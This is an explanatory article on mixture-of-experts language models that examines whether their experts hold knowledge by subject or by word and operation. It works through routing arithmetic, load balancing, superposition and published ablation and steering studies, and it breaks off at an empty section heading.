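# Do mixture-of-experts language models keep knowledge in separate experts?

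## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and what isolated knowledge would mean

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that predicts text using only a small part of itself for each word. An ordinary language model uses nearly all of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, for every word. In an MoE model, most layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each word. Engineers adopted the design to save computation, because it lets a model with a great many parameters run with about as much computation as a far smaller one. By 2026 it had become the usual way to build a very large language model.

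Nobody assigns subjects to the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer. Training adjusts the router and the experts together so that the whole model predicts the next word well, with some extra pressure to keep all the experts in use, and any division of labour is a by-product. If one expert held biology and another held tax law, someone could correct the biology, or delete the part of it that helps with making pathogens, by changing a few experts and leaving the rest of the model alone. Researchers disagree about how the experts actually divide the work. Some find that they divide text by subject, some find a division by kind of word or by operation, and some find that the router relies mostly on one small group of experts whatever the subject. Researchers disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "expert specialisation" for several different claims. Telling those claims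 apart requires some knowledge of how the layer works.

### The layer that experts go into

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table of embeddings. That vector is the token's first hidden state. The model then passes the hidden states of all the tokens through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a layer design called the transformer, which updates each hidden state twice. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the two updates as

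$$H = X + \text{SelfAttention}(\text{LN}(X)), \qquad Y = H + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(H)).$$

Here $X$ holds the hidden states that enter the layer, one row per token, and $Y$ holds those that leave it. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Self-attention moves information between positions. In "The capital of Kazakhstan is", for example, it can carry information about Kazakhstan to the position of "is", where the model has to produce the next word. FFN is the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time and can use information from other tokens only if attention has already brought it to that position.

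The plus signs mean that each of the two blocks adds a vector to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and every block reads from it and writes to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

Inside the feed-forward block, a common recipe in current models has two steps. In the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, the block computes

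$$\mathbf{h} = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x, \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{h},$$

where the three $W$s are matrices of parameters, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and roughly copies positive ones. The entries $h_1, h_2, \dots$ of $\mathbf{h}$ are the block's neurons. Writing $w_j$ for the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, the output is just $\sum_j h_j w_j$. So each neuron amounts to a pair: a pattern that it responds to in the incoming state, and a fixed vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to its response.

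Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a feed-forward block could be read as a key-value memory, with the patterns as keys and the added vectors as values. This makes the block a natural place to look for facts. For example, a key might match a hidden state meaning "Kazakhstan, capital of", and its value might push the prediction towards "Astana". Feed-forward blocks also hold most of a large model's parameters, so they have room for many facts. The algebra is consistent with storing a fact in one pair, but the fact could instead be spread across a thousand. Even if one pair did hold it, attention would have to bring "Kazakhstan" and "capital" together in one hidden state before the key could match.

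### Routing one token

An MoE layer keeps the attention block and swaps the single feed-forward block for $N$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, each of which is a feed-forward network with matrices of its own. The router is usually a single matrix $P$ with one row per expert. For a token with (normalised) hidden state $x$, the layer computes

$$s = Px, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x),$$

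where $S$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Each score $s_i$ measures how well the hidden state lines up with that expert's row of $P$. The formula for $g_i$ is a softmax, which turns the chosen scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The experts outside $S$ do not run.

If four experts have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k = 2$, the router picks experts 1 and 2. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, their weights are $7.39/10.11 \approx 0.73$ and $2.72/10.11 \approx 0.27$, and the layer adds $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_2(x)$ to the residual stream. Raising all four scores by 5 would not change the chosen experts or their weights, because the ranking and the softmax depend only on differences between scores.

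Models compute the weights differently. Some apply the softmax to all the experts before choosing, which gives 0.64 and 0.24 for the same two experts (the remaining 0.12 went to the two that did not run). Others pass each score separately through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then rescale the results. This gives 0.55 and 0.45, so the second expert has much more weight. The rule changes how much each expert contributes but not which experts the router picks, so anyone comparing weights across models needs to know which rule each model follows.

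A high weight also doesn't guarantee that an expert contributes much to the layer's output. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert chosen by the router may still return a vector close to zero. Suppose that $E_1(x) = (0.01, 0.02)$ and $E_2(x) = (3, -1)$ in the example above. Expert 1 has almost three quarters of the weight but adds only about $(0.007, 0.015)$. Expert 2 adds $(0.81, -0.27)$, which is nearly the whole output. Someone counting routing decisions would still record expert 1 as the main expert for this token.

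### Keeping all the experts in use

Without correction, training tends to overload a few experts. An expert that starts out slightly better receives more tokens, so it improves further while the other experts barely learn. Lopsided routing also wastes hardware, because the layer can't finish until its busiest expert has finished. Developers therefore add load balancing, which has two common forms.

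The older way adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified version,

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \left\| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{softmax}(Px_t) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2,$$

which takes the router's softmax over all $N$ experts, averages it over a batch of $T$ tokens and measures how far the average lies from an even split. With four experts the penalty is 0 if each gets a quarter of the average, and 0.75 if one expert gets everything. Evenness on average is all that it asks for. A router could send every line of biology to the same few experts and pay no penalty, as long as the other experts received their share of tokens from the rest of the batch. (How varied that batch is turns out to affect how far experts specialise.)

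The newer method gives each expert a bias and leaves the training objective unchanged. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it chooses the top $k$ experts, but not when it computes their weights. The training program lowers the bias of an overused expert and raises that of an underused one. If expert 2 in the example had a bias of −0.8 from overuse and expert 3 had a bias of +0.5 from underuse, the adjusted scores would be 2, 0.2, 0.5 and −1. The router would then pick experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12 computed from their original scores of 2 and 0. Both methods are in current use. Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trained with an added loss, and Trinity-Mini-Base was trained without one.

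The penalty affects routing by changing the matrix $P$ during training, and the router still selects experts purely by how well they match the hidden state. A bias can override that match for some tokens, as in the example. With both methods, some of the routing in a finished model reflects the need to keep every expert in use.

### Shared experts, small experts and the scale of current models

Two further changes to the basic layer are common. The first is to add a shared expert, which runs for every token whatever the router picks, so the layer's output becomes $E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x)$. DeepSeek introduced shared experts in its models on the reasoning that balanced experts would otherwise each have to learn the same common material, such as English grammar. The second is to use many small experts, called fine-grained experts. Cutting each expert into four and having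 the router pick four times as many keeps the number of parameters and the computation per token the same but allows far more combinations, which is the main argument for doing it. Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, picks 2 of 8 experts in each layer, so there are 28 possible combinations per layer. Picking 4 of 128 allows about 10.7 million.

Mistral Large 4, Mistral's largest model as of October 2026, uses the second pattern. Mistral announced it on 6 October with 1 trillion total parameters (all those the model stores) and 49 billion active parameters (those used to process a single token), and released the weights on 29 October. According to *Mistral Large 4*, a German-language news report from news.at, the model has 128 experts, of which 4 run at each step together with 1 shared expert. The report takes an active count of about 52 billion from the model card, slightly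 above the 49 billion Mistral announced.

The ratio of experts used to experts available, called routing sparsity, is 4/128 here, or 3.1%. The share of parameters in use is higher, at 4.9%. The difference comes from the parts that run for every token, and it allows a rough estimate of their size. Let $A$ be the parameters that always run and $R$ those in the routed experts. Then $A + R = 1000$ billion and $A + \frac{4}{128}R = 49$ billion, which gives $R \approx 982$ billion and $A \approx 18$ billion. (With the model card's 52 billion, $A$ comes to about 21 billion.)

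The same calculation works for other models. Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, also has 128 experts with 4 active. It has 1 shared expert and 6.5 billion active parameters, according to *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide from vLLM, a software project for running models. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, uses 8 of 384 experts in each MoE layer, according to vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*.

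| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts picked | Active share of total | Estimated parameters that always run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 billion | 49 billion | 4 of 128 (3.1%) | 4.9% | 18 billion |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 4 of 128 (3.1%) | 5.5% | 3 billion |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,020 billion | 42 billion | 8 of 384 (2.1%) | 4.1% | 21 billion |

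The last column is calculated from rounded figures. The calculation assumes that all routed experts in a model are the same size, and it includes whatever parameters the two Mistral models use for images. The part that always runs is about 2% of the whole model, but roughly 40 to 50% of what any one token passes through.

### What every token has in common

That 40 to 50% consists of the embeddings, the attention blocks, the routers, any shared experts, and any layers without experts (MiMo-V2.5-Pro has one such dense layer out of 70). A question about cell division and a question about Roman law both use these same parameters. If some of the model's knowledge of cell division is stored in them, disabling routed experts won't remove it, and editing these parameters could also damage the model's knowledge of Roman law.

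The experts also share the residual stream, which carries their inputs and outputs but has no parameters of its own. An expert in layer 20 receives a hidden state that attention and the experts in the previous 19 layers have helped shape, so what it can do depends on them. Its output is then added to the stream, which every later layer and router takes as input. Disabling the expert slightly changes the hidden state entering layer 21, which may be enough to change which experts run there and in later layers, so the damage can spread through parts of the model that were not modified.

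The router also chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so it isn't obvious what "the biology expert" would refer to. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 69 MoE layers with 384 routed experts each, or 26,496 experts in total, and each token passes through 552 of them. If a body of knowledge has a location, it would be a set of experts spread over many layers. In the Kazakhstan example, one set of experts runs at "Kazakhstan" and another at "is", and attention connects the two positions. The model might retrieve the fact at "Kazakhstan" and only pass it along at "is", or it might retrieve the fact at "is". Recording only the experts that ran just before the answer could therefore miss the ones that supplied it.

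Knowledge could still be isolated, since most of the parameters are in routed experts. A model could keep its specialised facts there and use the shared parts for grammar and other general processing. But routing alone can't guarantee a clean separation, because all inputs share the rest of the model.

### Several features in one neuron

A second obstacle also exists in dense models, which are transformers without routing, where every token passes through all the feed-forward parameters. Researchers find that many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to just one concept is monosemantic. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Herbst and colleagues describe as storing more concepts than the network has dimensions, in directions nearly at right angles to each other.

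Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three features. It can assign them three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart: $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $c = (-0.5, -0.87)$. To check whether $a$ is present, a later layer takes the dot product of the neurons' activity with $a$. If only $a$ is present, the result is 1. If only $b$ or only $c$ is present, it is −0.5, which a function that cuts off negative numbers turns into 0. So two neurons can represent three features without error if the features occur one at a time. If $a$ and $b$ occur together, the results for both fall to 0.5. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that interfere far less than these. Since most concepts are also absent from most text, a network short of neurons gains more from representing extra features this way than it loses to interference.

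This arrangement makes it hard to delete a single feature, because removing either neuron affects more than one. Removing the second neuron leaves feature $a$ unchanged but turns both $b$ and $c$ into $(-0.5, 0)$, making them indistinguishable. Removing the first neuron deletes $a$, which may be the goal, but also removes part of the signal for $b$ and $c$.

Routing might reduce the pressure towards superposition, because an expert that runs on only some of the text has fewer features to represent. Whether it does so in large models is an empirical question. But even an expert made entirely of monosemantic neurons could hold unrelated knowledge. By the same arithmetic as before, each routed expert in MiMo-V2.5-Pro has roughly 38 million parameters, enough for thousands of neurons. One neuron might respond only to enzymes and another only to chess openings. Each would be easy to interpret,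 but deleting the expert would remove both. Removing knowledge one expert at a time therefore depends on whole experts being specialised, not just their neurons.

### Selectivity, necessity and exclusivity

The claim that an expert "specialises in biology" can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one of them to support another.

- **Selectivity:** the router sends biology to this expert more often than it sends text in general.
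- **Necessity:** the model needs this expert for biology, so that disabling it makes the model worse at biology.
- **Exclusivity:** the expert matters for little besides biology, so that disabling it leaves the rest of the model's abilities about where they were.

Functional isolation, which would let someone remove a body of knowledge by disabling certain experts, requires both necessity and exclusivity, but not selectivity. Let $\Delta_D(S)$ be the rise in the model's error on some body of text $D$ after someone disables the set of experts $S$. Biology is isolated in $S$ if $\Delta_{\text{biology}}(S)$ is large and $\Delta_{\text{other}}(S)$ is close to zero for every other kind of text one cares about.

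Selectivity is the easiest of the three to measure, since it takes only a count of routing decisions, but the counts can make an expert look much more specialised than it is. Suppose that biology makes up 2% of all tokens, and that an expert handles 12% of biology tokens but only 3% of tokens overall. The expert is four times as active on biology as it is on text overall, yet biology is only 8% of its work, because the biology tokens it handles are 0.24% of all tokens ($0.02 \times 0.12$), out of the 3% it handles in total. If the expert does useful work on the other 92%, deleting it would damage much more than biology.

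An expert can also be selective without being necessary. It may return almost nothing for the tokens it receives, as in the two-number example earlier. Or other experts may hold copies of the same knowledge, so the model loses little when one copy is disabled. Disabling experts one at a time would then reveal nothing important, even though disabling all the copies together might cause a large loss. This is why isolation is defined in terms of a set of experts.

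An expert can also easily be necessary for a subject without being exclusive to it. A shared expert is the extreme case because it runs on every token, whatever the subject, so disabling it could well ruin the model's performance on biology along with everything else. A large drop on biology questions therefore has to be compared with the drop on other questions, and preferably also with the drop from disabling the same number of experts at random, because removing almost any working part of a network does some harm.

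The same expert can also look more or less necessary depending on how the experimenter disables it. In the example with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the experimenter can let the router choose as before and replace expert 1's output with zeros, which leaves $0.27\,E_2(x)$. Alternatively, the experimenter can remove expert 1 before the router chooses. The router then picks experts 2 and 3, whose scores also differ by 1, so the layer outputs $0.73\,E_2(x) + 0.27\,E_3(x)$. Only this second method substitutes another expert for the one removed.

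Isolation is possible even with very little selectivity. An expert might run on a broad mixture of text and return something near zero for most of it, but contain a group of neurons that respond only to text about, say, viral genetics. Its routing counts would look flat, yet disabling it would remove some virology and hardly anything else. Someone going by the counts alone would pass over this expert and pick the one that runs on other subjects 92% of the time.

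## The case that experts divide knowledge by subject

The idea of giving different material to different experts is older than language models, and it began as a way to reduce interference in training. When a single network learns several tasks, every example adjusts the same weights, so a correction for one task can undo part of what the network had learned for another. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) expected this interference to cause slow learning and poor generalisation. Their paper, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described how to train many separate networks so that each learns to handle some of the cases. A gating network, the forerunner of today's router, sends each case to one or a few experts. A mistake then changes only the weights of those experts and the gating network.

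The same thing happens in a current MoE layer. An expert that the router doesn't pick adds nothing to the output, so it receives no correction from that token. Suppose the router sends most biology to one group of experts and most tax law to another. Training on tax law then does little damage to the biology group, and the model should predict both subjects better than if they had shared the same weights. The best theoretical reason to expect subject experts is that training favours routing that predicts well, and so should favour a split like this one even though nobody specifies it.

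### Experts that compete and experts that blend

Jacobs and colleagues also noticed that separation depends on how the system combines its experts. Earlier versions added up the experts' outputs $o_i$, each in proportion to a weight $p_i$, and compared the blend with the desired output $d$. The 1991 proposal was to charge each expert for its own distance from $d$:

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\| d - \sum_i p_i o_i \Big\|^2, \qquad E_{\text{compete}} = \sum_i p_i\, \| d - o_i \|^2.$$

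Suppose that $d = 1$ and that two experts, each with a weight of 0.5, produce 3 and −1. The blend is 1, so $E_{\text{blend}}$ is 0 and training changes neither expert, although neither is close to right. $E_{\text{compete}}$ is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$, so training moves each expert's output towards 1 independently of the other. With blending, if the first expert's output drops to 2, the second has to move to 0 to keep the blend correct. Training on the blend tends to produce solutions that use many experts for each case, whereas training experts to compete tends to leave each case to a single expert.

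The output of a current MoE layer is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so it has the coupling that Jacobs and colleagues wanted to remove, but only among experts that run on the same token. The interference argument is therefore a reason to expect some separation between groups of experts that rarely run together, but a much weaker reason to expect one expert to hold a subject by itself.

In their own experiment, which was tiny by present standards, networks learned to tell four vowels apart using two frequencies measured in the speech of 75 people. A mixture of four experts reached the target error after an average of 1,124 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network with about as many parameters, and both then classified 90% of the test cases correctly. The experts did divide the task, with some learning to separate one pair of similar vowels and some the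 other pair. In every run, only two or three experts ended up being used, an outcome that load balancing now prevents.

In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, a follow-up on a harder vowel task, Nowlan and Hinton found that how the experts divided the task depended strongly on the gating network's input. A current router receives the hidden state, which can encode the word, its grammatical role, the style of the surrounding text and the topic all at once. The experts could divide by any of these, and the interference argument doesn't favour topic over the rest.

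### Why DeepSeek made its experts small

In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) set out to design a model in which each expert acquires "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". They argued that existing designs, with perhaps 8 or 16 large experts per layer, prevented this in two ways.

One problem, called knowledge hybridity, is that with so few experts, the tokens that reach any one of them are bound to cover many kinds of knowledge. The expert has to store all of it in the same parameters, where it is hard to use together. The other problem, called knowledge redundancy, is that different experts learn the same common material, which shared experts are meant to prevent. The copies take up parameters that could have held more distinctive knowledge.

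Smaller experts remedy hybridity. A layer that picks 2 of 16 experts has $\binom{16}{2} = 120$ combinations. Cutting each expert into four turns this into 8 of 64, which allows $\binom{64}{8} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368$. For a French patent on an enzyme, a layer with large experts has to use two that together cover French, patent language and biochemistry, and each will also have learned much else. A layer with small experts could use separate ones for each of the three and reuse the French expert for a novel. If one of the 64 small experts is shared to remedy redundancy, the router picks 7 of the other 63, which still allows about 553 million combinations.

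However, splitting experts into smaller ones doesn't reduce the share of text that each one sees, because using 8 of 64 experts per token instead of 2 of 16 is still 12.5%. A small expert therefore sees text as varied as a large one did. It can only be narrower in what it contributes to each token, and its speciality may then be something like "French" or "units of measurement" that cuts across subjects. With billions of combinations available, a body of knowledge could also depend more on which experts run together than on any one of them. That would help the model's performance but make it harder to delete a subject.

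Dai and colleagues tested the design against GShard, an earlier design that picks 2 of 16 large experts. Both models had 2 billion parameters, 0.3 billion of them active, and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The new design did better on every test, especially on questions a model has to answer from memory. On TriviaQA, a trivia test without supporting documents, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 16.6%. On RACE-high, where the model reads a passage containing the answer, it rose only from 30.4% to 31.7%.

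That pattern looks like better storage of facts, but it doesn't show that the facts are stored apart. A GShard model with experts 1.5 times as large matched the new design's overall prediction error and scored 15.7% on TriviaQA. A comparison model in which 16 full-sized experts all ran on every token, so that routing separated nothing, scored 16.5%. (Dai and colleagues also disabled experts in the trained model, which bears more directly on redundancy.)

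### Counting where each kind of text goes

The most quoted evidence for subject experts comes from counts of routing decisions. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, released a model with 7 billion parameters together with its training data and code, and proposed a simple measure of domain specialisation:

$$\text{specialisation}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i, D}}{N_D}.$$

$N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, and $N_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those tokens that the router sends to expert $E_i$. OLMoE picks 8 of 64 experts in each layer for each token, so a router that spread every domain evenly would send 12.5% of each domain's tokens to each expert.

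Many experts in OLMoE were far from that baseline. In layer 0, the first layer, one expert ran on nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. In layer 7, GitHub code and arXiv papers often used the same experts. Text from C4, a broad crawl of the web, was spread much more evenly across experts, as one would expect of a mixture of subjects. Mixtral, which picks 2 of 8 experts for each token, stayed near its baseline of 25% for every domain and layer. Muennighoff and colleagues guessed that its developers had started all its experts as copies of one dense model, which would leave them less room to diverge. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but people still use the measure and draw the same inferences from it.

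If an expert's value for code is 0%, it never runs on code, so removing it can't change how the model handles code. A high value is much weaker evidence. Like the biology expert in the earlier example, the layer-0 expert could run on nearly every arXiv token and still run mostly on other text. Routing counts also can't detect redundant knowledge, although Muennighoff and colleagues took OLMoE's uneven routing as a sign that its experts hold little of it. Two experts that run on entirely different text can each contain a copy of the same grammar, which is the kind of redundancy that Dai and colleagues set out to remove.

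The bigger difficulty is that domains differ in more than knowledge. Scientific papers also differ from novels in vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation and markup, and the router could respond to any of these. The share near 100% at layer 0 has to include words like "the" and "of", so the router can't be relying on technical terms alone, and the first attention block must already have added information from the surrounding text. At that depth, though, attention can draw only on the raw word embeddings. If the papers included their typesetting commands, a few nearby backslashes would be enough to mark a token as arXiv.

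Vocabulary could explain the apparent division by subject in later layers equally well. One layer-7 expert that is rarely used on books specialises in tokens such as "sq", "YR" and "GHz", while one of the experts used most on books specialises in words for family members. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that specialisation by domain and by vocabulary are closely linked, since each domain has its own distribution of words. An expert for family words would look like a fiction expert in the counts even if it stored nothing about the plots of novels.

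### Holding the word fixed

Mixtral's developers, among others, had looked for topic experts and found that routing seemed to follow individual words instead. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues used two kinds of sentence pair to test whether individual words fully explain the routing.

In one test, the same word appeared in two sentences, either in the same sense or in different senses ("carry your camping gear", "sound carries well over water"). In the other, only one word in the sentence changed. For example, "glorious" in "my last show was glorious" was replaced with a near-synonym ("splendid") or a word with another meaning ("notable"). Each prompt was a request to define the word in the context of one sentence, and it ended on that word. Olson and colleagues then counted how many experts the two sentences shared in each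 layer.

Some overlap happens by chance, and more of it in models that pick a larger share of their experts. If a layer picks $k$ of $N$ experts and two tokens share $o$ of them, random picking would give an average overlap of $k^2/N$, so the comparison uses

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N},$$

which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical choices. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256, so chance overlap is 0.25 of an expert, and two tokens that share six experts score $5.75/7.75 \approx 0.74$.

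In all six models tested, from DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 16 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 with about 670 billion, overlap was higher when the meaning stayed the same. The probability of seeing such a difference by chance was below 0.001 for the shared-word pairs and below 0.0001 for the substitutions. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and generally larger in bigger models, though Llama-4-Scout's was strong for its size.

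Each test controls for a weakness in the other. Two sentences that use "carry" in the same sense may also have similar surrounding words, but the substitution test holds those words fixed. Synonyms may be routed alike because their embeddings are similar, an explanation the shared-word test rules out by comparing uses of the same word. So the router in these models responds to the meaning of words, not just their spelling.

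The choice of experts depends only weakly on a word's sense, however. The scores differed by a few hundredths, and in DeepSeek-R1 a difference of 0.05 would amount to about 0.4 of an expert out of the eight picked. A word's sense is also very different from a subject. Two senses of "carry" don't belong to separate bodies of knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show where a model stores knowledge about either.

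### Turning up the experts for one subject

Intervening on an expert should tell us more about knowledge than a count does, because it can show whether the expert matters. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports interventions on ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and concludes that domain-specific experts exist.

They first ranked the tokens in exam questions by influence, using how strongly the model's error responds to each token's embedding. The top fraction, somewhere between 15% and 50%, counted as domain-specific tokens and the rest as common ones. Each expert $e$ then received the score

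$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big],$$

where $P(e \mid D)$ is how often the expert runs on domain $D$ and the bracket measures how much it favours influential tokens. An expert that runs on 20% of the tokens in maths questions, 70% of them influential, scores $0.2 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.08$. One that runs on 40%, of which 55% are influential, scores 0.04.

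In the main test, Do and colleagues tripled the routing weight of the single highest-scoring maths expert in each model. Accuracy on maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark, improved in all ten models, by between 3% and 45%. This is a surprising effect for one expert among hundreds or thousands. The sample was a tenth of the maths questions, probably about a hundred, so the smallest gains may be noise, but the largest are hard to attribute to chance.

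The score does not show that an expert is "domain-specific", because it takes no account of other subjects. An expert that favours the key words of exam questions in every subject would score just as well as one that runs only on maths. Do and colleagues also report results on what they call non-target domains, but these are different tests in the same subjects: graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and problems from a mathematics competition. They report no test of the maths experts on history, and no comparison with boosting a randomly chosen expert.

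The transfer between tests is some evidence for division by subject. The competition answers are whole numbers, while MMLU-Pro offers ten options, so experts that help on both are unlikely to be tied to one answer format. But the samples here are also small, with 30 problems in each competition set. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rise from 56.7% to 70.0% on the 2024 set means four more correct answers.

A larger comparison in the same paper weakens the case that experts divide knowledge by subject. It includes ordinary fine-tuning and RICE, an earlier method that boosts experts linked to reasoning, whatever the subject.

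| Model | Original | Reasoning experts boosted (RICE) | Fine-tuned | Subject experts boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.8% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.4% | 61.0% | 60.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 66.9% | 66.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |

These are averages over maths, biology, physics and chemistry on MMLU-Pro. The largest gain is in GPT-OSS-120B, but most of it also appears when the boosted experts are unrelated to the subject. Since three quite different changes each recover more than 11 points, the original score may reflect some general fault, such as reasoning that goes off course, more than a lack of subject knowledge. The GPT-OSS-20B results are better evidence for Do and colleagues, because scores rose when they boosted the experts they had chosen but fell when reasoning experts were boosted.

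The most telling evidence on where knowledge is stored comes from varying the steering settings. In GPT-OSS-20B, multiplying the weights of 20 selected biology experts (out of 768) by 5 raised biology accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%. Multiplying the weights by 0.1, which nearly switches those experts off, gave 77.0%, but accuracy should have fallen if they held the model's biology knowledge. The effect also varied erratically with the number of experts boosted. Boosting 20 or 30 helped, while boosting 5, 10 or 50 left accuracy below the original. Steering can evidently improve a model's answers, but this looks more like adjusting how the experts are mixed than finding where biology knowledge is stored.

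### Domain experts and driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, separated two properties that Do and colleagues combined. They call an expert a domain expert if the router picks it often and with confidence on one kind of text, and a driver expert if nudging its routing score changes the model's predictions a lot. This distinction is close to the one between selectivity and necessity. In Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE, all older models, they found that general experts with no marked preference made up most of the activity. Only a minority of experts specialised strongly, and driver experts had the most influence in the middle layers.

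They then lowered the routing scores of the domain experts, by a factor such as 0.8, and measured accuracy on the matching task.

| Task | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in TV dialogue | 51.4% → 44.1% | 60.8% → 55.3% | 61.3% → 54.2% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 80.1% → 78.1% | 84.6% → 81.3% | 81.2% → 80.4% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 63.2% → 63.0% | 47.6% → 45.5% | 60.1% → 59.0% |

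Every score fell, so these experts contribute to the task used to select them, unlike the biology experts in GPT-OSS-20B. The falls are largest for labelling emotions, which needs little factual knowledge, and mostly smallest for MMLU, which needs the most. If domain experts stored the facts, we would expect the opposite pattern.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the maths row. Dai and colleagues, who built DeepSeek-MoE, reported that its base version scored 18.8% on GSM8K, but Hu and colleagues give a starting score of 84.6% for what they say is the same version. Either the two groups scored the task very differently or there is a mistake. In each of the three models, Hu and colleagues also report the same maths result, to four decimal places, for boosting domain experts and for boosting driver experts.

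The three "domains" are datasets rather than subjects: television dialogue, arithmetic word problems, and multiple-choice questions on everything from anatomy to law (MMLU). They differ in format at least as much as in knowledge. The tokens that Hu and colleagues associate with MMLU's domain experts include "hypertension", "treaty" and "revolution", which come from both medicine and history but are all specialised vocabulary.

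### Separating knowledge from wording

Only one of these studies, by Olson and colleagues, controls for wording, and it tests word senses. Do and colleagues partly control for format by using other exams, but the chemistry exams still share the vocabulary of chemistry. The counts for OLMoE and the three tasks in *What Gets Activated* control for neither wording nor format.

A direct test would change the facts a question asks about and keep its wording nearly the same. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" and "Who wrote *Dead Souls*?" are worded almost identically, but the first draws on knowledge of English literature and the second on knowledge of Russian literature. If disabling some set of experts lowered accuracy on a few hundred questions like the second but not on questions like the first, wording could hardly explain the difference. It would also help to put the same fact into an exam question,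 a conversation and a line of a table, and see whether the same experts matter each time.

Without such controls, researchers can easily mistake a narrow skill for knowledge of a subject. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are often restricted to a domain but do precise jobs within it. They describe an expert in an early layer of OLMoE that responds to "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes word pieces that complete rare chemical names. This expert would receive many tokens from a chemistry textbook, so a count by domain could list it as a chemistry expert, even though it may only help spell chemical names.

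## The case that experts divide work by word and operation

An expert that helps spell chemical names fits an older account of MoE models, in which experts specialize in kinds of words or small operations rather than subjects. Researchers have found experts for punctuation, auxiliary verbs and closing brackets in models of quite different designs. If this account is right, a model has no biology expert to remove, because its knowledge of biology depends on many experts, most of which perform the same operations for other subjects too.

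### Punctuation, verbs and indentation

*ST-MoE* (2022) describes an early example, a model with an encoder that reads the input text and a decoder that writes the output. Some of the encoder's experts mostly handled punctuation, while others handled verbs, proper names, numbers, or conjunctions and articles. The decoder's experts showed no meaningful division, by grammar or by meaning. One suggested reason is that the decoder's router assigned tokens to experts in smaller groups (456 at a time, compared with 2,048 in the encoder), and each group covered a narrower range of meaning. The clearest early examples therefore come from the encoder, which most current language models lack.

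In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for subject experts in their model, Mixtral, by counting routing decisions in its first, middle and last layers on text from several sources. The router sent arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers to the eight experts in very similar proportions. Only a set of computer-generated maths problems differed slightly. The researchers did find regularities related to the form of the text. For example, the router always sent indentation in code to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

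They also measured how often two neighbouring tokens had the same top-ranked expert, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

| Text | Layer 0 | Layer 15 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 14.0% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Biology abstracts | 14.2% | 24.6% | 22.0% |
| Philosophy papers | 13.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Code from GitHub | 14.9% | 28.1% | 19.7% |

Neighbouring tokens are usually different words, so if routing depended only on the word, there would be no obvious reason for the repeat rate to double between layer 0 and layer 15. Something neighbours share, such as their phrase or passage, must affect routing in the middle of the model.

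### Routing by the token alone

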